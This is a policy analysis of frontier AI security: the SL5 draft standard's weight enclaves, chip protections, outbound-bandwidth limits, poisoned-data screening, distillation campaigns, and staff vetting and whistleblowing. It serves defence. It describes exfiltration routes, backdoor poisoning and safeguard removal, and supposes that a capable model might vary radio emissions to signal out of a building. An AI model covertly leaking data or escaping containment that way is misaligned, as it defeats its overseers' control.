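Drafters could combine the tests. The clause might cover any developer that has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model or spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in a year, along with any other model that reaches a set score on a hacking test. It would apply to unreleased models from the start of training. It should also cover cloud companies and anyone else who holds the weights, because a thief could steal them from any of these holders.

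### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can guard them. A guideline can still protect an open-weight model before publication, when a thief could steal the weights or an attacker could plant a backdoor. Afterward, the developer can publish the file's digital fingerprint so that users can check their copies. But a guideline that ignores the decision to publish would oddly forbid a company from guarding its weights badly while allowing it to give them to everyone.

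The main argument for restricting publication is that it can't be undone. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban a customer or repair a safeguard, but it can do none of this for copies that other people have downloaded. Safeguards are also easy to remove. Gomes cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that removing them takes a few dozen training examples and only minutes.

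Gomes argues that restriction can nevertheless make the world less safe, because it moves AI use to places where nobody monitors it. Few countries can train their own frontier models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 have regions with chips suited to AI. China and the United States together have nearly as many of these regions as all other countries combined. Without models to download, countries that cannot train their own would have to depend on foreign companies or turn to unofficial channels. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips despite American export controls, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

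This evidence is indirect. One case concerns chips and the other workplace bans, and neither shows what happens when a developer keeps its weights private. Gomes's second argument is that closed models are vulnerable too. Researchers broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's customisation service, using ten examples and less than $0.20. That experiment is evidence against trusting closed models blindly, but OpenAI can monitor or close that service, while a publisher has no such control over weights once they are downloaded.

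Gomes would keep weights open and build checks into the chips that run them. Those checks would take years to reach the chips already in use, and many smaller models run on ordinary consumer hardware. A stronger argument against restricting weights is that one country's restrictions achieve little if developers elsewhere publish equivalent models. An international guideline could address this problem where a national law cannot. The case for restriction is strongest for models well ahead of anything people can already download, and weak for the rest.

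Protecting a closed model's weights from theft delays the spread of its capabilities but does not prevent it, because the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. If the lag is eight months, someone who steals a closed model on its release day gets its capabilities eight months before they are free to download, and someone who steals it six months later gets them only two months early.

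A delay of months can still be valuable. Software companies, for example, used early access to Mythos Preview to fix flaws that the model had found. The benefit is larger for unreleased models, which are further ahead. The length of the delay depends partly on security, because stolen insights and distillation help followers catch up. A guideline could therefore require the most protection for the newest models and relax that requirement once tests show that an open model is equally dangerous.

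### Universities, small companies and secret projects

Universities can rarely afford a training run of 10²⁵ operations, so a compute threshold would exclude most of them. They may still hold sensitive weights, such as when a company lends an unreleased model to a safety researcher. A clause that covers whoever holds the weights would apply to that researcher's laboratory without restricting the rest of the university. The EU's AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, but a security guideline should not copy this exemption, because a model's purpose doesn't matter to a thief and an AGI company could describe most of its work as research.

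Sacks is mainly concerned about small companies. He warned in October that a bill drafted by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A minimum size would exempt most start-ups, and Anthropic's proposed threshold is meant for large developers. But a minimum size would also exempt a small company whose model can break into corporate networks. Drafters could cover such a company and let it meet the guideline by keeping its weights with a cloud provider that already has the required protections, which should cost far less than building its own.

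Military and secret state projects are the hardest to include. They may have no revenue, their computing budgets are classified, and outside testers never see their models. The AI Act excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. States would probably insist on the same exclusion in an international guideline. Because of the word "exclusively", a commercial model would still be covered if its developer also sold it to an army.

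A state could still apply the guideline to its own secret projects through classified rules and its own inspectors. It has strong reasons to protect them from theft, and it has the intelligence agencies whose help RAND thought SL5 would require. It has less reason to let outsiders check that a dangerous model can't escape during testing, although an escape could harm other countries. Even a state that refuses to disclose its security measures might therefore agree to common rules on containment, provided that other states learn of the project.

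## Controlling access to model weights

Chips have to read a model's weights every time the model trains or answers a question, so a developer can't lock the weights in a safe. The weights exist in several copies, and different people and programs can access each one. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Thiergart (2025) said that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops, though she expected laboratories to confine them to data centres.

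The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that Lisa Thiergart helps lead, brings together security engineers from frontier laboratories, government specialists and data-centre operators. According to *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group published version 0.1 of a draft standard for SL5 in March 2026 and updated it on 4 June without changing the version number or the main open questions. The draft adds stricter requirements to NIST's catalogue of controls, but only where a laboratory has to plan years ahead, as it does for buildings and chips.

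| Step | What can read the weights | Main controls in the SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The chips and the code running on them | Signed code, chips that shut out their host computer, screening of incoming data |
| Storage and transfer | Anyone who can use the decryption keys | Keys held in hardware, approval by two people, encrypted drives |
| Internal use | Tools that run, adjust or study the model | Weight enclaves, a limit on outgoing data |
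| Service to customers | The chips that produce the answers | None for the public, because the network has no outside connection |

### The isolated network and its enclaves

Under the draft, a laboratory would develop, train and use its most valuable models on a network with no connection to the internet. Inside that network, weight enclaves would hold the systems that need to read the weights directly. A narrow, monitored link would connect each enclave to the rest of the network.

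The second boundary makes sense because most research does not require the weights. A researcher studying how a model handles chemistry questions can send the questions into the enclave and get the answers back. Tracing which parts of the model produce an answer does require the weights, so the analysis software runs inside the enclave and only its results come out.

Only approved software may run in an enclave. Once staff have tested a program, the laboratory signs it by using a secret key to compute a code that matches only that exact file. The enclave's computers won't run anything without a valid signature, so an intruder can't simply bring in a copying tool. The draft also bans interactive coding, in which a researcher types a command, looks at the result and types another, in enclaves.

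Researchers can still run untested code elsewhere on the isolated network, in virtual machines with few privileges. Thiergart and colleagues allow this mainly for automated research, in which a model stays inside the enclave but writes its own experiments and runs their code outside it.

A signature proves that the laboratory approved a program, but the program may still be harmful. An attacker might also combine approved operations, each harmless alone, into a sequence that copies the weights out. One remedy is to make the chips run operations only in an approved order. *Open Questions*, the task force's list of unresolved issues, includes whether such checks are feasible for ordinary training and research.

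### Chips that shut out their host computer

Accelerators are the specialised chips that do most of the arithmetic in training and inference. In an ordinary server, a general-purpose host computer feeds them data and manages their work. Its operating system is large and complicated, and an attacker who takes it over may be able to read whatever the accelerators hold. The draft therefore requires accelerators that the host can't overrule, even with an administrator's privileges. They handle protected data in four steps:

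1. Encrypted data arrives in memory that the host can also reach.
2. The accelerator cuts off the host's access to that memory.
3. It decrypts the data and does the computation.
4. It encrypts the results and only then restores the host's access.

Accelerators also encrypt the data they send each other. Before exchanging data, each one proves its identity with a key that the manufacturer built into the hardware, and reports which firmware it started with. Firmware is the built-in software that runs the chip's other protections. An attacker who replaced it could switch those protections off, so the accelerator accepts only versions signed by the manufacturer.

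The weights still have to be unencrypted inside the chip while it computes, and someone with physical access could try to read them there. The draft therefore calls for chips that detect tampering. These chips might respond by erasing their data.

Current chips offer some of this. But confidential computing, which RAND relies on at SL4, was not built to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable attackers, according to *AI Security Priorities*. The agenda proposes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computing on them. It would run no general-purpose software and would have only a minimal interface, such as one that accepts a prompt and returns an answer.

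The module is still a proposal, and the task force does not know whether accelerators that meet its requirements will be available in time. A laboratory can't add the missing features after delivery, because the chipmaker has to include them before the design goes to the factory. An international guideline addressed only to AI developers would not cover the chipmakers, who decide whether to include these features.

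Laboratories also have to trust those companies and their suppliers. An attacker who alters a chip during manufacturing can install a hardware backdoor that bypasses every other protection. Under the draft, laboratories would vet suppliers, pass security requirements down to subcontractors and buy from several sources where they can. Staff would inspect critical hardware with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. Before accepting a delivery, they would also test a sample of accelerators to confirm that the host can't read protected memory and that the chips reject unsigned code.

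Sampling works well for finding a design flaw that affects every chip, but poorly for finding a few altered chips. If 10 chips in a delivery of 100,000 have a backdoor and the laboratory tests 1,000 at random, it has about a 10% chance of picking any of the 10. Even if it picks one, the test might miss a backdoor that stays inactive until it receives a secret signal. Buying from several suppliers limits the damage from one compromised supplier, but few companies make accelerators suitable for frontier training.

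### Screening what comes in

An isolated network still needs training data, code and prompts from outside, and any of these can carry an attack. Under the draft, all outside data first enters a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated detectors screen it for poisoned documents, attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and other hostile content. Whatever fails the screening goes into quarantine, where people review all of it or a sample.

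Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and they do not know whether research will close the gap. If an attacker put 25,000 poisoned documents online and the screen caught 99% of them, 250 would still get through, as many as Anthropic's researchers needed to plant a backdoor. Stricter detectors would raise more false alarms, and a false-alarm rate of even 0.1% on a billion documents would send a million harmless ones to the reviewers.

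The draft also requires a record of which detector version screened which data, so that staff can rescreen old data when detectors improve. Rescreening helps with data not yet used for training. If the laboratory has already trained a model on a poisoned document, finding the document does not remove its effect, and the laboratory may have to repair or retrain the model.

### Storing and moving the weights

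Encryption protects stored weights only if the keys are protected too. Under the draft, accelerators must keep their keys in a part of the chip that the host can't read. Two people must approve any operation on the weights, and at least one of them must belong to the most thoroughly vetted tier of staff. Software can enforce this two-person rule by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

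The enclaves are in rooms the draft calls Red Zones, which are built to the American government's rules for handling secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous, soundproofed barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through two interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Nobody may bring in a wireless device, and the rooms contain no cameras or microphones for video calls.

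Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals, which a state intelligence service can sometimes use to work out what the equipment is processing. A capable model might also vary these signals to send messages out of the building. The draft therefore requires shielding around the whole zone and, in enclaves, around each rack of computers. The rack shielding must cut signal power by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion, although the task force is still considering whether a weaker specification would be enough.

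Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies. If one device has a flaw or a hidden backdoor, the other still protects the data. Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone must also travel through hardened, alarmed conduits, even when it is encrypted. Enclaves at different sites may not connect to each other directly. Staff who need to move a full set of weights must carry it on encrypted drives.

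### How long it would take to copy the weights

The weights of a frontier model fill an enormous file, while the answers and results that researchers need are usually small. The draft takes advantage of this difference with a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. The time needed to copy the weights, in seconds, is

t = 8Nb / (cB)

Here N is the number of parameters (the individual weights), b is the number of bytes per parameter, c is how many times smaller compression makes the file, and B is the limit in bits a second. The 8 converts bytes into bits. One trillion one-byte parameters come to 8 × 10¹² bits. Copying them takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, at a gigabit (10⁹ bits) a second, and about 93 days at a megabit a second.

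| Limit on outgoing data | Uncompressed | Compressed fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 23 days |
| 100 kilobits a second | 2.5 years | 7.6 months |

A thief could realistically compress the weights by storing each one less precisely and accepting a somewhat worse model. A laboratory that uses the uncompressed size to set its limit on outbound data may therefore have much less time to stop a theft than it thinks.

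Thiergart and colleagues have not chosen a number, because the right limit depends on the size of the model and on the attacker. The choice is hard because a limit low enough to delay theft can also be too low for ordinary use. Under the formula, holding off a thief for three years, assuming fourfold compression, would require a limit of about 21 kilobits a second. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a token takes about 32 bits and a model writes 50 of them a second, each answer in progress uses 1,600 bits a second. A limit of 21 kilobits then allows 13 answers at once, which would hardly be enough for a small research group, while a limit of one megabit allows about 625, which might be.

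A looser limit is useful only if someone notices the theft before it is complete. RAND warns that advanced attackers usually go undetected for years, so 93 days may not be enough. The draft therefore adds monitoring of the amount of data leaving and of any hidden messages in it. The laboratory also has to count the data leaving all copies of a model together, because an intruder who controls ten enclaves holding the same model could take a different tenth from each and finish in 9.3 days instead of 93.

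The bandwidth limit does not protect small secrets. At one megabit a second, ten kilobytes of code describing a new training method would leave in less than a tenth of a second. The limit also gives little protection to small models, since an eight-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would take about 18 hours to copy out. It does not stop someone from walking out with a drive or feeding in poisoned data, or a customer from learning from the model's answers.

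The limit also makes it harder to train one model at several sites, because the sites have to exchange updates that can be as large as the model itself. At one megabit a second, a single uncompressed update of a trillion bytes would take 93 days to send. A courier with encrypted drives might need only a day, but conventional training exchanges updates every few seconds.

The task force is unsure whether even several encryption devices in a row could secure a long-distance link against a state. If they can't, its rule on physical drives could prevent training across sites altogether. A training method that let each site work alone for days between exchanges would fit the rule, but it would be useful only if the resulting model was good enough. Without such a method, the rule favours companies that can fit a whole training run into a single site.

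### The cost to research and the case for starting early

AI researchers work by trying things quickly, and the draft slows them down in several ways. An engineer whose program fails in an enclave can't fix it and rerun it at once, because the new version needs testing and a signature. Large sets of results use up the limit on outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways around this, such as putting tools that need a lot of data inside the enclave, summarising results before they leave and removing a model's written reasoning from its answers. Staff use that reasoning to watch for misbehaviour, so a laboratory that removed it would have to run its safety monitoring inside the enclave too.

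In her 2025 talk, Thiergart herself warned that the extreme separation of information common in American government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She also thought it would be extremely hard to persuade engineers to move to data centres in the desert. To avoid both problems, the draft would put only the systems that need the weights in enclaves and allow freer work on the rest of the network. But the rest of the network must also be in Red Zones, so many researchers would still have to work in rooms without windows or phones.

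Under the proposal, laboratories would not have to accept all of these restrictions now, but they would prepare so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an earlier statement of the goal by the SL5 Task Force, gave three to six months. Nobody can shield a finished building or redesign a chip in that time, so a laboratory that wants the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 has to start on these items immediately.

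This argument is strongest for buildings and chips, where a feature is far easier to include in the design than to add later. A laboratory can also install the hardware for a bandwidth limit now and set the limit when it knows the size of the model. The argument is weaker for measures that may not work, such as screening for poisoned data, where more research may be a better use of money than building early. Preparation also leaves the hardest decision for later, since a company could pay for shielded buildings and then not use them properly because a rival was moving faster.

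The timetable may be too slow even if everyone keeps to it. Thiergart said in May 2025 that the infrastructure needed to be in place in one to two years. The SL5 Task Force has warned that, on the default path, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI has automated much of AI research. To speed things up, Thiergart suggested that governments reward better security with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations.

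### Serving customers

A company earns money from a model by letting outsiders use it, and an isolated network prevents that. The SL5 draft covers models in use as well as in training, but its network has no systems the public can reach. Thiergart's 2025 list of unsolved problems included whether a laboratory could keep running its models for users at all under SL5. RAND had avoided the problem by exempting copies in production use from full isolation.

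A bandwidth limit does little to protect the weights of a popular model. At 1,600 bits a second for each answer, a million simultaneous answers need 1.6 gigabits a second. A thief who took over the whole link could copy a trillion one-byte parameters in about 83 minutes. If a laboratory keeps one copy of a model in an enclave and serves another to the public, the thief will target the public copy. Enclaves therefore protect a model best before its release, or when the laboratory sells only a smaller version of it.

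An attacker who controls the servers can also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking answers for this hidden data. A model produces nearly the same text when it gets the same prompt under the same settings, so comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy can reveal alterations. The check is meant to raise security from SL3 to SL4 by increasing the time needed to copy the weights covertly from minutes and hours to days and years. It would not catch a customer who collects answers, because those answers are genuine.

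### Copying a model through its answers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying the abilities of its model Claude through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. According to the company's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, breaking Anthropic's terms of service and its rules on which countries may use the model.

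These campaigns did not need access to model weights. They averaged about 670 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts could have looked like ordinary customers. If each answer had 1,000 tokens of four bytes each, 16 million answers would total only 64 gigabytes, about 6% of the size of a trillion-byte weight file. Even a limit of one megabit per second would let that much through in six days.

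In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of another campaign, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* put the figure for Alibaba at 151 million queries by September. One distillation case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, Anthropic's strongest.

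Anthropic has a commercial interest in these claims, but the American government has since made similar ones. In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026) on the distillation of American models by Chinese firms. The agencies named six Chinese companies and concluded that distillation was the core of these companies' AI development and that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. They said one of them, Moonshot, had trained its Kimi-K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

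Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after the original R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions. This does not disprove the accusation, but it is a reason to be cautious about the advisory's account of which models were used to train which.

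Chinese critics object to the accusation. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who points out that distillation is common throughout the industry and sees the allegations as an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and legitimate when a company uses it on its own models. The dispute is about whether a company may use it on a rival's model without permission and through disguised accounts. States that disagree about this may find it easier to agree on rules against stealing weights.

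The disguises make the practice hard to stop. According to the three agencies, the companies buy access through "transfer stations", grey-market services that pass on requests and hide who sent them. When a provider blocks one route, software switches to another. The agencies recommend that AI companies share information with cloud providers and each other, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, and look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. Altered answers make the stolen data less valuable, but a customer the company wrongly suspects would also get worse answers without knowing it. The copiers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

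In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic can't count the campaigns it fails to detect, so the true reduction may be smaller. A 90% cut to a campaign of 151 million exchanges would still leave about 15 million, nearly as many as the three laboratories collected in the February case.

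## Vetting staff and protecting research secrets

A limit on outgoing data protects weights because the files are enormous, but it does not stop an engineer from explaining a training method in conversation. Insights are spread across code, slides and people's memories, and a thief needs only one of these sources. A laboratory can keep its weights on a few servers, but many engineers need the training recipe to do their jobs. Rivals can even work out some ideas, such as the concept of reasoning models, from a finished product.

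### How insights leak

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their framework for insights in July 2026. They started from RAND's earlier list of attacks on weights and consulted 20 experts, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco. The new list has 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories:

| Category | Vectors for weights | Vectors for insights |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 |
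| Compromising credentials | 4 | 3 |
| Undermining access control | 4 | 2 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 2 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 5 |
| Unusual routes to data or networks | 3 | 9 |
| Physical access | 7 | 9 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 |

Ordinary digital intrusion accounts for 10 vectors, down from 15, while surveillance, physical access and human intelligence together account for 25, up from 15. Some of this change may only reflect how the team divided up the entries, but six vectors are new. A spy can photograph a screen through a window, hide a microphone in a meeting room or read over someone's shoulder on a train. Former employees take what they know to their next job. An attacker can also poison a model's training data so that the model leaks secrets in response to a trigger.

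The remaining new vector is elicitation, in which a spy draws out secrets through a seemingly innocent conversation. AI researchers are easy targets because their field values open discussion and they may not know which technical details their employer considers secret.

The experts worried most about human-intelligence attacks. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees or exposed passwords, because these attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Three of the 20 experts specialised in human-intelligence attacks and only one in AI research, so the framework is better evidence of how spies work than of which security measures researchers would tolerate.

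AI tools can leak secrets inside the company too. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may suggest a secret technique to an engineer who has no access to it. A laboratory can reduce this risk by giving the assistant only the access its user has.

### What each level changes at work

RAND's main defence is compartmentalisation, meaning each person sees only the part of the research they need. The framework has five cumulative insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), matched to the five attacker capacities. Each one adds to the protections for weights at the same level.

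Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a fictional researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data. She wants to know how the efficiency of another team's secret training recipe depends on the data. In a company with no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop.

At ISL1 her day hardly changes. She logs in securely and can read the whole recipe in the other team's files, as can anyone who steals any employee's login.

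At ISL2, only the training team can open those files. Chen asks her manager, who asks the team's leader, who sends a summary of what she needs. The company manages her phone and laptop, approves her browser extensions and trains her to recognise attempts to steal secrets. The limits on sharing still depend on managers' judgement.

At ISL3, software enforces the limits. Each compartment has a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. A member of the training team writes Chen a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the monitoring system raises an alert because the training team's compartment and hers have never exchanged information before. Chen can't use her own laptop for research or plug in a USB drive. She has to lock away her notes when she leaves her desk, and security staff make random checks. Software learns how she normally works and flags unusual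 behaviour.

At ISL4 the restrictions extend into her private life. She needs approval for some foreign travel and must report relationships that could expose her to pressure. The company reviews her papers and advises her on using social media. She leaves her phone outside the secure area, and guards may search her bag on the way out. Two people must approve the summary she wants, and her copy carries a hidden marker that identifies the copy as hers if it leaks. The company may also plant slightly altered recipes to trace leaks.

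At ISL5, Chen does not know who works in the other compartment. Her request goes through an office whose staff are not allowed to see technical content. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it to her compartment on a drive. She can't work on insights from home and may have to live on site.

Compartments limit the size of a loss better than they prevent one. Suppose a laboratory has five compartments and a spy service has an independent 20% chance of recruiting someone in each. The service then has a 67% chance of getting into at least one, but only a 0.03% chance of getting into all five. Without compartments, any one recruit could hand over everything. The benefit is large if a thief needs several parts of a method to use it, but small if the most valuable idea can be explained in two sentences.

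RAND's experts largely agreed that the higher levels would greatly reduce productivity, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. If the restrictions slowed research by 20%, a laboratory would lose about 2.4 months of progress a year. For a company concerned only with its lead, the restrictions make sense only if leaks would otherwise help its rivals by more than 2.4 months a year. A common guideline makes the slowdown easier to accept because it slows the rivals too.

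Some insights give a company an advantage for only a few weeks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each laboratory to decide which ones to protect. A guideline could ask laboratories to keep their lists of protected insights short and give each insight an expiry date, after which staff may discuss or publish it unless someone justifies an extension.

### Staff tiers in the SL5 draft

Compartments do little good if the people inside them are spies. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, would assign every job to one of five sensitivity levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5), according to its access to protected models and critical systems:

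| Tier | Vetting | Monitoring | Main obligations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background questionnaire, repeated every 18 months at SenL-1 | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Same questionnaire | More intensive | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and referees | More intensive still | Two-person rules, notice of travel |
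| SenL-5 | Same as SenL-4, repeated every 13 months | Close monitoring of work on restricted systems | Rules for people who handle weights, restrictions after employment |

The questionnaire follows the US government's security clearance form, but the laboratory checks the answers only against sources a private company may lawfully use. A change of role or a warning from the monitoring system can trigger new checks at any time. New staff may start work before their vetting is complete if the laboratory adds other controls.

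The draft allows only SenL-5 staff to enter its Red Zones without an escort. The whole internal network is in these zones, so a laboratory would have to vet most of its researchers to the highest tier or escort them all day. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, from a later working copy of the standard, focuses instead on people with unescorted access to weight enclaves. Applying the escort rule only to the enclaves would affect far fewer people.

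### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about Google's AI chips and computing systems. Prosecutors said he uploaded the material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. In 2023 he founded a company in China, Zhisuan, that proposed to train large AI models, and he applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government.

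In January 2026, a San Francisco jury deliberated for three hours before convicting the former Google engineer on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, all the counts he faced (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* presents the theft as being for China's benefit, but the espionage convictions did not stand.

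On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of espionage and upheld the theft convictions. Business Today (2026) reports that the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

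Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervision, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Business Today reports a fine of $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

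Google's defences were weak enough that an employee's crude theft of files went on for 11 months. Prosecutors alleged in the 2024 indictment that he copied text from Google's files into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. They also alleged that a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as though he was at work while he was in China.

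Several ISL3 measures address these failures. Copy-and-paste controls can block the transfer into an unapproved app, and data-loss prevention software can scan outgoing data for secret material. At ISL4 the operating system also marks every copy of a secret file, so converting the file to a new format should not hide where the text came from. Random in-person checks might have exposed the borrowed badge.

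Vetting at hiring would probably have found nothing, because the thefts began three years later. Repeated checks would have been more likely to find something, since by 2023 Ding had his own company and SenL-3 staff face limits on second jobs. This doesn't prove that the measures would have stopped him. He chose a method that was easy to detect, and if he had memorised one good idea instead of copying 2,000 pages, none of these technical controls would have detected it.

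### Government clearances and foreign researchers

A private employer can't investigate its staff the way a government can. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains the law in California, where most leading American laboratories have their headquarters. An employer that orders an investigative report from an outside firm must tell the employee in writing, get written permission and let the employee request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a candidate its counterintelligence assessment.

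The US Employee Polygraph Protection Act also bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars them from rejecting people because of their national origin, with an exception for jobs under a federal security programme. California voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. A laboratory there can hold former staff to their promises of secrecy, but it generally could not use the SL5 draft's post-employment restrictions to stop them from joining a rival.

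The main argument for government clearances is that investigators can use intelligence that no company can see. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum directed American security agencies to offer AI companies help securing their models, including help vetting staff. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive evidence and give the laboratory only a recommendation. The SL5 Task Force expects a formal partnership with the government to give the strongest assurance, though this may require new legislation.

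People with security clearances can still spy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite two spies who held American clearances while they were spying: Ana Montes, whom a foreign service recruited through her political views, and Robert Hanssen, who did it for money. A secret recommendation is also hard for an honest employee to challenge, and it gives the government power over who may work at a private laboratory.

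Clearances would also shut out many of the researchers laboratories depend on. At ISL5, only people cleared by a single country can access certain insights, which are not routinely shared with foreign staff. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some of these researchers are American citizens, so a citizenship rule would exclude fewer than 70%, but probably still a large share.

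Events in June 2026 showed how disruptive such a rule could be. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, including for its own foreign employees. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

Just Security recommends judging people by their contacts and conduct, as already happens in some cases under American export rules. Investigators look for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents, or business and financial ties there. Ding's company and his application to the talent programme are this kind of evidence, and looking for it does not mean treating every Chinese engineer as a suspect. Most employees would need only basic checks, while people who could move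 weights or disable a model's safeguards would face much closer scrutiny.

Vetting people on their contacts and conduct also suits an international guideline because it does not depend on one country's clearance system. The guideline could specify what vetting must establish for each tier and let states choose who does it. National export laws would still apply, and some American licences are practically unavailable for Chinese nationals.

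### Secrecy and safety disclosure

Measures that stop spies can also stop honest employees from reporting dangers. Suppose a laboratory dismisses several safety researchers after they discuss weaknesses in its monitoring with an outside evaluator. The laboratory says they broke its policy on sensitive information and their views on safety played no part, while the researchers say talking to the evaluator was their job.

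Parts of both accounts could be true. The researchers could have broken the policy while doing useful safety work, and the company could have enforced it for reasons unrelated to their views. Whoever is right, colleagues who can't tell which conversations are allowed will probably say less to evaluators. A guideline can reduce that uncertainty by setting clear rules before a dispute begins.

The international body should require each company to sign a written agreement with every outside evaluator, naming the staff who may speak to the evaluator, the secure channels they may use and the subjects they may discuss. The company should not punish staff who keep to the agreement. Evaluators should have access to test results, incidents and monitoring failures by default, because these rarely reveal how to build a better model. Sharing code and training recipes should require approval, with a deadline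 for the decision so that the company can't block an evaluation by delaying. Evaluators who need to see such secrets could read them on the company's premises after passing the same vetting as its staff. Spies could also target evaluators, as they could international inspectors.

Employees also need a way to report a danger when the company does not want an evaluator to hear about it. RAND includes whistleblower protection at ISL2, but describes it as a way for staff to report security concerns. A guideline should extend it to safety concerns and name a recipient outside the company, such as a regulator with staff cleared to hear secrets. Confidentiality agreements should include an exception for such reports. If the protection covered only reports to this recipient, a spy who passed secrets to a rival could not claim it. Where national law already protects wider disclosure, the guideline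 should leave that protection in place.

A reporting channel is little use if the company can see who uses it. At ISL4, security staff may analyse the content of employees' communications and who they contact, and can use hidden markers to trace a document to the person who shared it. The guideline should therefore forbid companies from monitoring the protected channel or using markers to identify people who report through it.

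An employee who sees only one compartment of a project may not recognise a danger that depends on several. A small safety team could have access to all of them, but that conflicts with RAND's ISL5 rule that nobody works across the most sensitive compartments. The team would also be an obvious target for spies. Without an exception to the rule, though, nobody at the laboratory could assess the whole system, so drafters could allow one for this team and require the strictest vetting and two-person access to files.

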